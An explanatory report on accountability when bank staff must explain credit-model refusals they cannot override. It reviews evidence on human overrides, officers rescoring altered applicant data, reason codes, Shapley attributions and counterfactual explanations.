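# Accountability for AI decisions that staff must explain but cannot override

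## What it means to answer for a decision one cannot change

When someone applies for a loan at a bank branch, a loan officer usually takes the application, checks the papers and later tells the applicant the result. Traditionally the officer also made the decision, or could call the colleague who did. At some banks a computer system now decides, and the officer does the rest of the job. When the system refuses a loan, the customer wants to know why. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), an interview study of 16 American workers who use AI systems on the job, quotes a young banker on this situation: "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." The officer did not make the decision, cannot change it, and may know little about how it was made.

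Authority is the power to make or change a decision. Accountability is the duty to justify a decision to someone and to bear the consequences if the justification fails. An explanation is an account of how a decision was reached, and someone who had no part in the decision can give one. To override a system is to replace its decision in a single case with a human one. A bank officer who is allowed to override has authority, even if they rarely use it. An officer who is not allowed to override can still correct a mistyped income and resubmit the application, but this changes only the system's input, and the system still makes the decision.

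### What a credit model does

The European Union's banking authority (EBA, 2025) describes credit scoring as evaluating people's creditworthiness and assigning them scores. The lender starts with records of past borrowers' income, debts and missed payments, and of whether each person repaid. A learning algorithm searches those records for combinations of facts associated with default. The technique is often fairly old. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that the European Central Bank (ECB) held with 13 banks, where credit scoring relied mainly on models built from decision trees. A decision tree sorts borrowers by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether debts exceed a certain share of income, and a model may combine hundreds of trees.

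For a new applicant the model produces a number, typically an estimated probability of default. That number becomes a decision only when the lender adds a cut-off. In the simplest version, the lender earns an amount *m* on a loan that the customer repays and loses an amount *L* on one that goes bad. If *p* is the probability of default, lending pays on average when (1 − *p*)*m* is greater than *pL*, which is the same as *p* being smaller than *m*/(*m* + *L*). Say the bank would earn €800 on the car loan and lose €6,000 if it failed. The cut-off is then 800/6,800, a little under 12%. (Real lenders weigh other things too, such as how much risk they want on their books.)

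The bank refuses a customer whose estimated risk of default is 13%. If the estimate is accurate, 87 of every 100 such customers would have repaid, but the bank refuses them all because it cannot tell which 13 would not. A refusal can therefore be sound policy and still be wrong about a particular customer, and neither the customer nor the staff member explaining it can know whether it was.

People chose the records and the algorithm, somebody in the bank set the cut-off, and somebody ruled that the branch may not depart from it. When researchers write that authority has shifted to an AI system, they are using a shorthand, which is useful because no person looks at the individual case.

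That ruling also separates a system that decides from one that advises, even if both use the same model. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, a 2019 paper on a software toolkit for explaining AI models, describes the advisory kind, in which a loan officer consults a model but typically makes the final decision. ProtoDash, one of the toolkit's algorithms, finds earlier customers with similar profiles and shows how they repaid, so that the officer can judge whether the model's prediction is plausible. If the officer no longer makes the final decision, this display loses most of its purpose, because the officer cannot act on any doubt it raises and other people's repayment histories are not much use to the customer applying for the loan.

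### Assistant, arbiter and manager

Lee and colleagues identified three roles that an AI system can have in a workplace, based on who decides and who answers for the decision. They interviewed six physicians, five bank employees and five people whose work an AI system scheduled or steered. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half, and participants demonstrated the systems they used.

An *assistant* supports a worker who makes the decision and answers for it. The physicians, for example, used software that flagged anomalies on scans or suggested diagnoses, and they weighed and sometimes rejected its output as an ordinary part of their practice.

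An *arbiter* issues the decision itself. At the banks, automated underwriting systems (software that assesses loan applications) approved or denied loans, and employees passed on the decisions and answered to the customers.

The third role, *manager*, covers systems whose output sets what workers do by default. Some of these systems assigned shifts or stations, while others only made recommendations, which the employer expected staff to follow. Workers could depart from the output, but they answered to colleagues and superiors for doing so. "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team," a recruiting director told Lee and colleagues. Some of these workers still formally made the decision, but in practice the output stood unless somebody was willing to argue against it.

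Lee and colleagues use the term *accountability-authority asymmetry* for the mismatch that arises when workers remain accountable for outcomes over which authority has moved, partly or wholly, to an AI system. The physicians showed little of this asymmetry and the bankers showed the most. The study also calls an employee in the bankers' position an *explainer-of-record*, meaning the person through whom an institution answers for its automated decision to the person affected.

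This section focuses on the arbiter role because it leaves employees no way to act on their doubts. A radiologist who distrusts the software reads the scan differently, and the recruiting director can argue with the team. But a loan officer who believes the system has misjudged a customer must still deliver the refusal to that customer, who cannot inspect the system and bears the result.

The typology rests on a small sample in which, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, role and industry coincide. Every arbiter in the study was a bank's underwriting system, so the interviews alone cannot show whether the bankers' difficulties come from the role or from banking. In *‘Let Me Explain’*, a comparative field study, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić found experts presenting AI decisions they could not overturn in biotechnology and recruitment as well as in banking. Within recruitment, the recruiting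 director could reject a recommendation by giving reasons, but the recruiters Mayer and colleagues studied could not. That suggests the role depends more on the employer's rule than on the trade, though two studies are thin support for a general claim.

### Explaining, defending and being liable

Lee and colleagues define accountability by asking who must "justify, explain, or absorb the consequences" of a decision. The definition suits an interview study, because workers feel all three as one pressure. It is too broad for judging whether an arrangement is fair, because it combines three duties that different people can hold.

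Explaining the refused car loan means telling the customer what the decision was, which facts counted against the application and, ideally, what would have to change for a different result. Staff need information and some skill in conveying it to do this, but they do not need to agree with the decision.

Defending the refusal means maintaining that it was right. An officer can do that honestly only with grounds for believing it, and sometimes there are grounds for believing the refusal was wrong. Two bankers in the American interviews described bankruptcies that had followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster, and judged from experience that the system had missed what mattered. An officer in that position can truthfully explain that the bankruptcy counted against the customer, but cannot defend the refusal without saying something the officer does not believe.

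A staff member who is liable for the refusal may have to pay compensation, receive a reprimand or lose a bonus if it turns out to be wrong. The usual objection to holding people responsible for what they could not control applies fully here.

A bank may fairly ask an officer for the first of these without the other two. It does something similar when it asks an employee to explain an account fee that head office set. But the request is fair only if the bank also gives the officer the reasons for the decision. An officer who must explain a refusal without access to the reasons can either admit ignorance or make something up.

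Explaining other people's decisions is ordinary work. Gate agents explain cancelled flights and clerks turn away late forms, and few people think these workers are wronged by having to explain what they cannot change. But the clerk can point to the deadline, and the person turned away can read it. A loan officer explaining the decision of a model made of hundreds of decision trees has no such rule to point to. Customers have also long treated the loan officer as the person whose judgement counts, and they continue to do so when the model makes the decision.

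This is partly why the duties are hard to separate in front of a customer. A customer who asks "why?" is asking both what caused the refusal and what justifies it. An officer who replies that the customer's debts are high for their income has given a cause, but will probably seem to agree with the refusal. Adding "I would have approved it" separates explaining the refusal from agreeing with it, but it undermines the employer and gives the customer a grievance with no obvious place to take it.

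*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a theoretical paper about how organisations commit themselves to decisions, proposes that answerability should be proportionate to influence and control. It notes that different people may commission a system, maintain the evidence behind it, approve its use and act on its output. Under this principle, the officer in the car loan case would answer for recording the income correctly and conveying the decision honestly. The model's builders would answer for its accuracy, and senior management for the cut-off and the rule against overriding. The paper also proposes that authorisation is real only if the person giving it has an effective opportunity to alter, limit or refuse the action. A loan officer who signs a refusal letter without being able to change the decision has not authorised it in this sense. The principle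 of proportionate answerability is a proposal about how organisations ought to work, and a bank can ignore it.

Some financial regulators have been moving towards a similar emphasis. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a "human in the loop", a person placed somewhere in an automated process. On that view, a person at the end of the process is no substitute for the firm answering for its systems. That still leaves open who inside the firm answers. Legal duties to give customers reasons fall mainly on the lender as an institution, but a customer in a branch deals with an employee.

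### How far banks have automated the decision

General figures on AI use in banking are high but are a poor guide to its use in lending. According to Starling Insights, Pedro Machado, a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, said in February 2026 that over 85% of large European banks use AI in some form, including for legal analysis and IT operations. AI credit scoring looked much rarer when the ECB prepared its 2025 workshops. Ten of the 13 participating banks used it, and the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) puts those ten at about 67% of the large banks that had reported using it in live operation. That implies roughly 15 such banks, while the ECB's data collection for 2024 covered 110.

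Within the workshop group, AI models supported human decisions on most loans. The exception was small retail loans, which might include a car loan. The ECB describes these as "sometimes" automated on one slide and "often" on another, so the evidence is imprecise. Banks kept more human oversight for larger, riskier or more complicated applications. None used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to score credit, and none let a model keep learning after deployment. The banks supplied this information themselves, the ECB did not audit it, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so few banks to the whole sector.

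British figures also suggest caution. According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, a 2024 Bank of England survey found that 55% of AI uses at financial firms involved some automated decision-making, but only about 2% involved fully autonomous decisions. These percentages count types of use across a whole firm, so one use could cover a handful of decisions or every small loan a bank makes.

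All but a few banks at the workshops described some human involvement in credit scoring, but they meant different things by it. In some cases, the ECB found, the human in the loop had a role like the loan officer's, "limited to explaining the credit decision to customer on demand".

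## Why lenders remove the power to override, and what it costs

A lender that forbids its officers to override the credit model gives up the use of what those officers know about their customers. Some lenders think the benefits outweigh this loss, and they have serious reasons for thinking so.

### The case for taking the power away

The simplest argument for removing overrides is consistency. If nobody can depart from the cut-off, two people with the same record get the same answer at any branch. The lender can also test and correct a single rule, which it cannot do with the private habits of several thousand officers. Automated decisions are also quicker. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, cites earlier research in which automation sped up loan processing without raising the risk of default.

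The best evidence on loan quality comes from a randomised experiment. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied a large American car lender that in 2013 launched software able to decide in place of its human underwriters. The lender randomly assigned about two million applications to the software or a person, with equal probability, and made some 140,000 loans. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' and defaulted 6.8% less often, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. According to the published version of the paper (2024), people and software did about equally well on safe, simple loans, but the software did better on risky and complicated ones. That is evidence against the view that human judgement is most valuable in hard cases.

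Part of that gap came from incentives. The lender required special approval and a higher interest rate when a loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Its human underwriters, who were bidding against other lenders, favoured risky borrowers just under that limit and charged them less. Among loans just under the limit, those approved by the software had a default rate 8 percentage points lower after three years than those approved by the underwriters.

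Paying loan officers by volume can make their use of discretion even worse. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013) examines a bank that moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay. Those officers made 31% more loans, and the likelihood of default rose by 28%. They used their discretion more than before, but their own risk assessments did not predict who would default, so a bank loses little by taking discretion away from such officers.

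Judgement also lets in prejudice. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary of research on American mortgages, reports that lenders who met applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable non-minority applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, object that this line of research leaves out applicants' credit scores. Their confidential data included those scores, as well as what government-backed underwriting software, which cannot use race, had recommended before the lender decided.

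In 2018 and 2019, American mortgage lenders turned down about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Differences in recorded risk explained most of the gap. About 2 percentage points remained unexplained for Black applicants and about 1 for Hispanic and Asian applicants, and Bhutta and colleagues attribute at least some of that to risk factors they could not observe. A comparable study of the early 1990s found an unexplained gap of about 8 points. Biased overrides of the software are therefore probably a smaller problem in American mortgage lending than they once were, though regulators watch that market unusually closely.

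A lender may be able to reduce bias without abolishing the override. Chen, Dong and colleagues (*Does FinTech Reduce Human Biases?*, 2023) studied a Chinese company that lends against cars, where borrowers from outside the area got smaller loans than locals on collateral of the same value. The gap shrank substantially once an algorithm made the lending decision by default. Officers could still adjust the result, but the later version of the paper shows that they did so only modestly. Giving officers a credit score only as advice had no visible effect.

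The car-loan experiment leaves the same possibility open, because it compared software with people who made every decision themselves. A lender considering a ban on overrides has a narrower choice between software alone and software plus an officer who can sometimes overrule it.

### What an officer can add

The usual argument for keeping the officer's power to override is that officers can use *soft information*, meaning facts about a borrower that are relevant to repayment but hard to put in a database, such as whether a son will help with the instalments or the story behind a lawsuit. Income and recorded debts are *hard information*. A model can also weigh a hard fact badly in an unusual case. Khoei gives the example of a past bankruptcy, which stays on an American credit report for seven to ten years and can lower the score of someone whose finances have since recovered.

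Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used American credit score with a machine-learning model of default and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those it rated low. Exposing those errors took a better model, however, and Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found that a machine-learning model substantially outperformed loan officers at processing hard information. If officers should have the power to override a model, it is mainly because they may have information the model lacks.

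*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, where officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020 and software decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then brought officers back because a new cap on interest rates had limited its ability to charge risky borrowers more, and because it wanted to reach businesses for which soft information probably mattered more. The software now uses over 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. A randomly assigned officer interviews the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons.

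Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. For 61% of these loans, the officer had overruled the software's recommendation to refuse. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, nearly 9% more than the estimated 12,109 yuan if the lender had followed the software. However, the officers' changes reduced profit on about 43% of the loans.

Most of the gain came from lending larger amounts. Once the researchers accounted for the amount, rate and term of each loan, overruling a refusal no longer had a significant effect of its own. The result is therefore clearer support for letting officers adjust loans than for letting them approve refused applicants.

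How much officers added depended heavily on the circumstances. Their contribution, as a share of the money lent, was 0.46 percentage points higher when their notes recorded family support for the borrower, and 0.44 points higher when the notes explained a lawsuit or an odd cash flow. It was one point lower when officer and borrower came from the same place, which looks like favouritism. It was 0.7 points lower when the officer was behind colleagues in the number of approvals, which the lender displayed live on a large screen in the meeting room.

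The biggest loss, about 1.5 points, came with borrowers who already had loans elsewhere. Chen and colleagues think the software handles these complicated files better and that officers didn't defer to it enough (*algorithm aversion*). Officers also did worse during the busiest hours and around public holidays, which the researchers put down to fatigue.

In July 2024 the lender began to judge officers on defaults as well as on the number of loans. The loss associated with a shared hometown dropped from about 1.6 points to 0.3, and notes about family support became more valuable. But the losses linked to algorithm aversion and busy hours grew. The new pay rules seem to have improved officers' motives without reducing their fatigue or their distrust of the algorithm.

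All these estimates depend on what the lender would have earned by following the software, which nobody observed. Liu (2026), discussing *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, objects most strongly to the assumption that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the software's terms. If an officer doubles the recommended amount and the borrower defaults because of it, the calculation still counts the smaller loan as a default, and so understates the officer's mistake. Chen and colleagues got similar results after leaving out loans in default, but those are the loans in dispute. The lender also recovers most of its principal, sometimes by contacting a borrower's relatives, so its profit is a poor measure of whether a loan was good for the customer.

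*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment that avoids some of these problems. It involved a credit-scoring company and 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. A random half of the suppliers got an on-screen slider to raise or lower the credit line that the software recommended. Their customers later paid better and had better credit scores than the other half's. The improvement appeared only among customers that were private firms with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. Where several suppliers were competing for a customer, discretion increased credit risk but also brought in more orders. By analogy, a loan officer's judgement should help most with applicants who have a limited credit history, but add little for someone with twenty years of recorded borrowing.

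How staff override also matters. In the Arizona State University interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the information-systems researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which people evaluating loans improved on an already accurate algorithm in a small number of cases, mostly where the factors behind a recommendation seemed to contradict one another. Showing evaluators those factors barely changed how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but they chose better when to disagree. Wrong refusals fell without a significant rise in bad approvals, whereas evaluators who disagreed too much made decisions worse. Lu doesn't give the sizes of these effects, so they carry less weight here than the results of the other experiments.

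### When the past stops being a guide

A model trained on ordinary years can fail when conditions change, and a lender that has kept its underwriters can fall back on them. Khoei studied car loans from the American finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Both lenders automated noticeably more decisions above certain credit scores. Borrowers just above and just below those scores were otherwise similar, which allows a fair comparison of automated and human decisions.

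Before the pandemic, loans approved by the software and by human underwriters did equally well. Afterwards, the software's loans were an estimated 9.1 percentage points more likely to default within two years. Khoei's explanation is that the underwriters, unlike the software, tightened their terms because they could see that government relief was inflating credit scores and that some industries were about to lay people off.

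The size of that estimate is hard to trust. Only 1.4% of loans in the sample defaulted within two years, and crossing one of the thresholds raised the chance of an automated decision by about eight points, so the method has to scale up a small difference. The direction is more believable because it matches a broader comparison, in which two-year defaults at fully automated lenders rose by 1.9 points relative to lenders that also used people. The gap between software and underwriters later narrowed, probably because lenders retrained their models on newer data. In the meantime, the fully automated lenders had no underwriters to send applications to. Even the mixed lenders shifted only 2.6% of their loans to human review because trained staff were scarce.

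### Officers who cannot change the decision can change the data

Loan officers who cannot override a rejection still have reasons to want the loan approved. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) uses records from a major European bank where officers could neither overrule an automatic rejection nor add soft information, but could change the customer's details and ask for a new score. Across 242,011 consumer loan applications between May 2008 and June 2010, officers ran the scoring an average of 1.83 times per application.

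Repeat attempts were most common just below the cut-off. When the bank tightened the cut-off in January 2009, the jump in attempts moved to the new one. Some of this was surely honest correction. But loans that officers had rescored more often were more likely to default, and the default rate was 10–15% higher for a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of attempts. In one case, an officer cut a customer's recorded debts from €23,000 to €10,000 and slightly raised the income, and the application passed. The officer then tried €19,000, which failed, and changed the figure back to €10,000.

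The bank paid bonuses on lending volume without deducting for defaults, and it left sales targets unchanged when it tightened the standard. Its official systems kept only the last scoring attempt. An override at the Zhejiang lender at least includes a name and a written reason, while a doctored debt figure looks like any other entry. Officers presumably have less to edit at lenders that get most of their data directly from outside sources. Where officers still type in the figures, a ban on overriding needs an audit of the inputs and probably a different bonus scheme.

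### Refused applicants leave no repayment record

A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it approves the loan. An applicant it refuses may borrow elsewhere on different terms, or not borrow at all, so the lender never finds out whether they would have repaid its loan. Wrong refusals therefore go unseen and are easy to mistake for prudence, whereas bad approvals show up in the accounts as losses.

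The record of overrides is lopsided because the bank sees how a loan turns out only if it makes the loan. It can therefore document an officer's rash approvals of applicants the software would have refused, but not needless refusals of applicants the software would have approved. For the same reason, the bank can check the software's refusals only where an officer overruled them.

Loans approved by override can make money overall even if they default more often than a bank's other loans. Take the earlier car loan, with €800 to gain and €6,000 to lose. If an officer overturns 100 refusals and 11 of those borrowers default, the bank loses €66,000 on the 11 and earns €71,200 on the other 89. Yet if only 4% of the bank's ordinary loans fail, the officer's loans will turn up among the bad debts at nearly three times the usual rate. Compliance Action's *Question & Answer* (1999), an advice column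 for American bankers, recommended looking at bad debts and treated a disproportionate number of overridden refusals among them as "concrete evidence that the system works (and the loan officer doesn't)". An auditor following that advice would blame the officer even though the overrides made money.

Missing refusals are also a problem for the Zhejiang study, because Chinese privacy rules prevent the lender from keeping data on rejected applicants. Chen, Cheng and colleagues reply that officers rarely rejected anyone the software had approved, so in nearly all the missing cases both rejected the applicant and the officer added nothing. Liu accepts this for the average result but doubts that it protects the findings on soft information. If officers approve mainly when they have a favourable story to record, the benefit of the story is partly an effect of selection. A study of what officers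 add also counts a case as zero when software and officer both wrongly refuse someone, even though a person who would have repaid is left without a loan.

Forbidding overrides leaves a bank knowing even less about the applicants its model refuses. The model's training records include few such people, and each overridden refusal adds a little information about them. A bank could learn more by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though it would have to accept some extra defaults.

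### One desk or the whole bank

*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Germany, draws on interviews with people involved in lending. It describes several kinds of staff with different powers, a variety that studies of loan officers can miss. The systems they worked with mostly used fixed if-then rules rather than models that learn.

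The typical arrangement worked like a traffic light. Green meant approval and red meant rejection. For yellow, a risk analyst examined the applicant's finances and made the final decision. Front-desk staff took applications, advised customers and could see the credit scores, but had no authority over green or red results.

American lenders divide the work similarly. Bhutta and colleagues note that mortgage loan officers help applicants with their documents but do not make the final credit decision. Many of the car lenders in Khoei's study automatically approve or reject some applications and refer others to a credit analyst.

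Even when the officer facing the customer cannot override a decision, someone else at the bank may therefore be able to. René Stephan, a business customer adviser interviewed by HIIG, recalled parents on parental leave to whom Stephan would not have expected the bank to be able to offer a mortgage. A caseworker found their situation understandable and said to process the application manually. Stephan had no power to approve the loan but got the family a different answer by knowing whom to ask.

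A customer should not have to depend on that. Whether customers can insist on a review by the second desk depends on the bank's review route and, in some places, on a legal right to human review. The traffic light also limits what the second desk can do, because analysts normally receive the yellow cases. An applicant with an unusual story and a clearly bad score gets a red light, and no analyst looks at the file unless someone at the front desk raises it. HIIG found that many staff did not understand how the system worked, and some could not tell whether it used fixed rules or AI. Staff who do not know why an applicant got a red light will struggle to recognise which cases to raise with an analyst.

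## How a credit model's refusal becomes a list of reasons

When a credit model refuses an applicant, the loan officer may see little more than the result and a few *reason codes*. A reason code is a short standard phrase that names a factor that lowered the applicant's score, such as "length of time at address". Software picks the codes, and the officer has to use them to explain the refusal to the applicant.

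A hypothetical freelance translator applies to a bank for a loan. The translator earns well, moved house a few months ago and has clients who pay in occasional large sums. The bank's model gives points for three factors, and the translator scores 90, 10 short of the 100 needed for a loan.

### From the application to the printed list

The bank first turns the translator's circumstances into database fields. It reduces months of account statements to one figure for how much the balance swings, and records the house move as a number of months at the current address. The balance figure omits the cause of the swings, so large invoices and a gambling habit can produce the same number. An officer who heard about the invoices from the translator may have nowhere to enter them.

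A traditional scorecard converts each field into points and adds them up. The same answer always gets the same points, whatever else is in the file. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of a customer who is using 85% of their available credit. The scorecard assigns the same points for that whether the customer has a clean fifteen-year record or a two-year record with recent missed payments. A model made of decision trees can treat these two cases differently, but then staff can no longer look up a fixed number of points for heavy credit use.

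An applicant with 90 points falls below the cut-off and is refused, as is one with 99 or 30. An officer who sees only the result cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless application, though the two customers need different advice.

To find reasons, the software compares the customer's score with a better one and divides the difference among the factors, a step called *attribution*. It then matches factors to codes, and one code may cover several fields. Sudjianto and Burakov group a customer's card balance, credit limit and share of the limit in use, because any two of them determine the third. They point out that a large contribution from the group does not show which of the three to name. A customer who owes very little on a card with a tiny limit may be told that their card debt is too high.

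The printed list gives only the few largest reasons, often four, and usually omits their sizes and everything in the customer's favour. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a model on 32,581 public loan records and found that an applicant's four largest factors made up 72% of the total attribution on average, so a list of four would leave out more than a quarter of what moved the score.

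### Points lost, and against whom

For a scorecard that simply adds points, attribution is subtraction. If the applicant has *s* points on a factor and the comparison case, or *baseline*, has *b* points, then

points lost = *b* − *s*.

The losses on all the factors add up to the gap between the baseline's total and the applicant's. The formula doesn't determine the baseline. Two obvious choices are the best possible answers and the average applicant's answers.

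| Factor | Translator | Best | Average | Lost against best | Lost against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account swings | 20 | 60 | 45 | 40 | 25 |
| Time at address | 15 | 65 | 30 | 50 | 15 |
| Income | 55 | 60 | 40 | 5 | −15 |
| Total | 90 | 185 | 115 | 95 | 25 |

The main reason for the refusal is time at address if the applicant is compared with the best values, but swings in the account balance if the comparison is with the average. Both calculations are correct, and the score and the decision are the same in each. But an officer given the first result will start by talking about the house move, while an officer given the second will start with the bank balance.

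The best-value baseline tends to pick out factors with a wide range of points. Even the average applicant, who passes with 115 points, loses 35 on address, more than on any other factor. A bank that uses this baseline will give many refused applicants their address as a reason.

An officer who blames income in this example misleads the translator, whose income is above average. Even the best possible income would raise the total only to 95, which is still a refusal, so the translator could spend a year finding better-paying clients, apply again and be refused again. The mistake is easy to make because income appears on the list measured against the best values, with a loss of 5 points, and customers readily believe that a bank turned them down over income.

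A bank that uses an average as its baseline must decide whose average to use. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that official American guidance gives two example groups, all applicants and those at or slightly above the passing score, but requires neither. An average over all applicants fails when the lender is strict. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) describes an applicant, Ruth, who still needs a way to get approved even though her predicted outcome is better than average. Comparing her with the average therefore shows no overall shortfall to explain.

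Sudjianto and Burakov used simulated credit records to measure how much the baseline matters. They compared each refused applicant with 50 applicants who had only just passed. Switching from 50 drawn at random from that group to the 50 that the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant changed the main reason for 32% of refusals. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, which they had written themselves, changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of comparison group mattered a good deal more than the model's errors.

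In one case, an applicant had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. In the comparison with the broad group, missed payments were the main reason for refusal, and card use didn't count against the applicant at all. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments too, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so card use became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. Comparison with the similar group shows what separated this applicant from people in much the same position who passed, but it gives less weight to the missed payment, which still raised the applicant's risk.

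### When factors act together

Subtraction works because the translator's scorecard scores each factor separately. Suppose the bank adds a rule that subtracts another 12 points from anyone with both large account swings and a short stay at their address. The translator now has 78 points, 37 below the average applicant, and the software must attribute the extra 12 to one factor or the other.

*Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it, settle this by averaging. The software starts with the average applicant and switches the factors to the translator's values one at a time, recording the points lost at each switch. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results for each factor. In general,

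φ(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ].

The number of factors is *n*, and the sum runs over every set *S* of factors that leaves out factor *j*. The term *v*(*S*) is the number of points lost when the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *j*.

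The three factors can switch in six orders. In half of them, account swings switch before address and take off 25 points. In the other half, they switch after address, trigger the new rule and take off 37. The Shapley value for account swings is the average, 31. The same calculation gives 21 for address and −15 for income, and the three values add up to 37. Without the new rule, the order would make no difference and each Shapley value would equal the points lost in the table.

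The even split is a convention for dividing up a score and a poor guide to what the customer should do. If the translator's account became as steady as the average applicant's, the extra penalty would also disappear, and the score would rise by 37, more than the 31 attributed to account swings. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, warn against treating a factor's contribution to the present score as a measure of how the score would respond if that factor changed.

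Lenders have taken up the method to explain refusals. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) adapts it to the reasons American lenders must give. Shanklin and colleagues report that researchers at Wells Fargo developed the procedure and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related fields into factors that staff can communicate, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and lists the factors with the largest Shapley values.

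The most widely used software version, SHAP, instead explains the difference between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction for a chosen set of people. Bauer and colleagues point out that a lender's choice of this set could, deliberately or by accident, make a sensitive factor such as gender look less influential.

Exact calculation requires 64 runs of the model for each comparison with six factors, and more than a million with 20. Software therefore often relies on approximations, a limitation that de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso also stress in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*.

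### What would have changed the decision

A *counterfactual explanation* is a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Software usually finds one by rerunning the model with altered applicant details and looking for small changes that turn a refusal into an approval.

On the original scorecard, the translator is 10 points short. Raising the score for account swings from 20 to 30 would be enough, and so would raising the score for address from 15 to 25. Income alone would not be enough, because the translator can gain only 5 more points there. This is much closer to what the customer wants to know than either list of points lost, but the officer still needs to turn the points into actions. The translator can ask clients to pay monthly, though somebody has to say how much steadier the balance must become to earn 10 points. Only waiting will lengthen the stay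 at the address.

A refusal usually has many counterfactuals. The translator could also get 5 points from income and 5 from steadier payments. Bauer and colleagues describe a tool, DiCE, that deliberately offers several different routes. For a customer with a score of 640 who needs approval, it might suggest raising income from 40,000 to 60,000, or cutting the share of available credit in use from 85% to 30%. Somebody must choose which routes to show. A bank could favour those that put the responsibility on the customer and omit one that would expose unlawful treatment.

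A counterfactual also holds only for the model and cut-off that produced it. If the bank retrains the model or raises the cut-off before the translator applies again, 10 more points may not be enough.

### True reasons that an officer cannot use

Suppose the bank uses a single code, "unstable financial situation", for both account swings and time at address. The code is accurate in that those two factors took the most points off the translator's score. But when the translator asks what is unstable, the officer doesn't know whether the phrase refers to the balance, the address or the freelance work. The officer therefore can't check the record for a mistake, suggest a change or notice that the invoices explain the swings. The translator, who earns more than most applicants, may well feel insulted.

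The officer would need the field behind the code, the customer's figure and a figure for comparison. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) includes a sample refusal text with all three. The text gives the length of the loan as the main reason and compares the 48 months requested with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants. A customer can respond to that, perhaps by asking for a shorter loan.

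Some codes look specific and accurately reflect the model, but still mislead. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the applicant with the missed payment had a credit history of more than 24 years. Against the broad comparison group, the age of the credit file was the second-largest reason for the low score. An officer who saw "length of credit history" on the list would naturally tell this customer that their history was too short. But the simulated model treated a long history as worse for people who used a lot of their credit, a pattern the researchers had deliberately built in.

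Lenders can prevent some of these reversals by restricting the model. De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso report on a study of American peer-to-peer loans that compared an unrestricted model with one in which, for example, higher income could never increase the estimated risk. The restrictions reduced accuracy only slightly, in the second decimal place, and the most important factors overall stayed much the same. But they pulled individual estimates towards the middle, so the model became worse at recognising very safe and very risky borrowers. That is a real drawback, but staff could at least rely on a reason pointing in the direction they expect.

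A reason can also be true but useless when the factor it names already includes other factors. Pratama and Tseng's model relied heavily on the lender's internal loan grade, which reflects the customer's credit history. Past default ranked only sixteenth of 17 factors, because the grade already accounted for most of its influence. A customer who is told that the problem is their grade learns almost nothing, and may never hear about the old default that lowered it.

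### When the explanation misstates the model

A simple scorecard's decision can be explained by the same points that produced it. Explanations of complicated models usually come from separate software that probes the finished model from outside. SHAP and LIME both work this way. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's record, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula can be wrong wherever the model behaves in a more complicated way.

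Because the probing switches factors one by one between two applicants, it may also produce an impossible one, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years of credit history. The model was not trained on such people, so its scores for them may be arbitrary, yet those scores enter the calculation. Sudjianto and Burakov kept closely linked fields together to reduce this problem, but did not check whether combinations across the groups were plausible.

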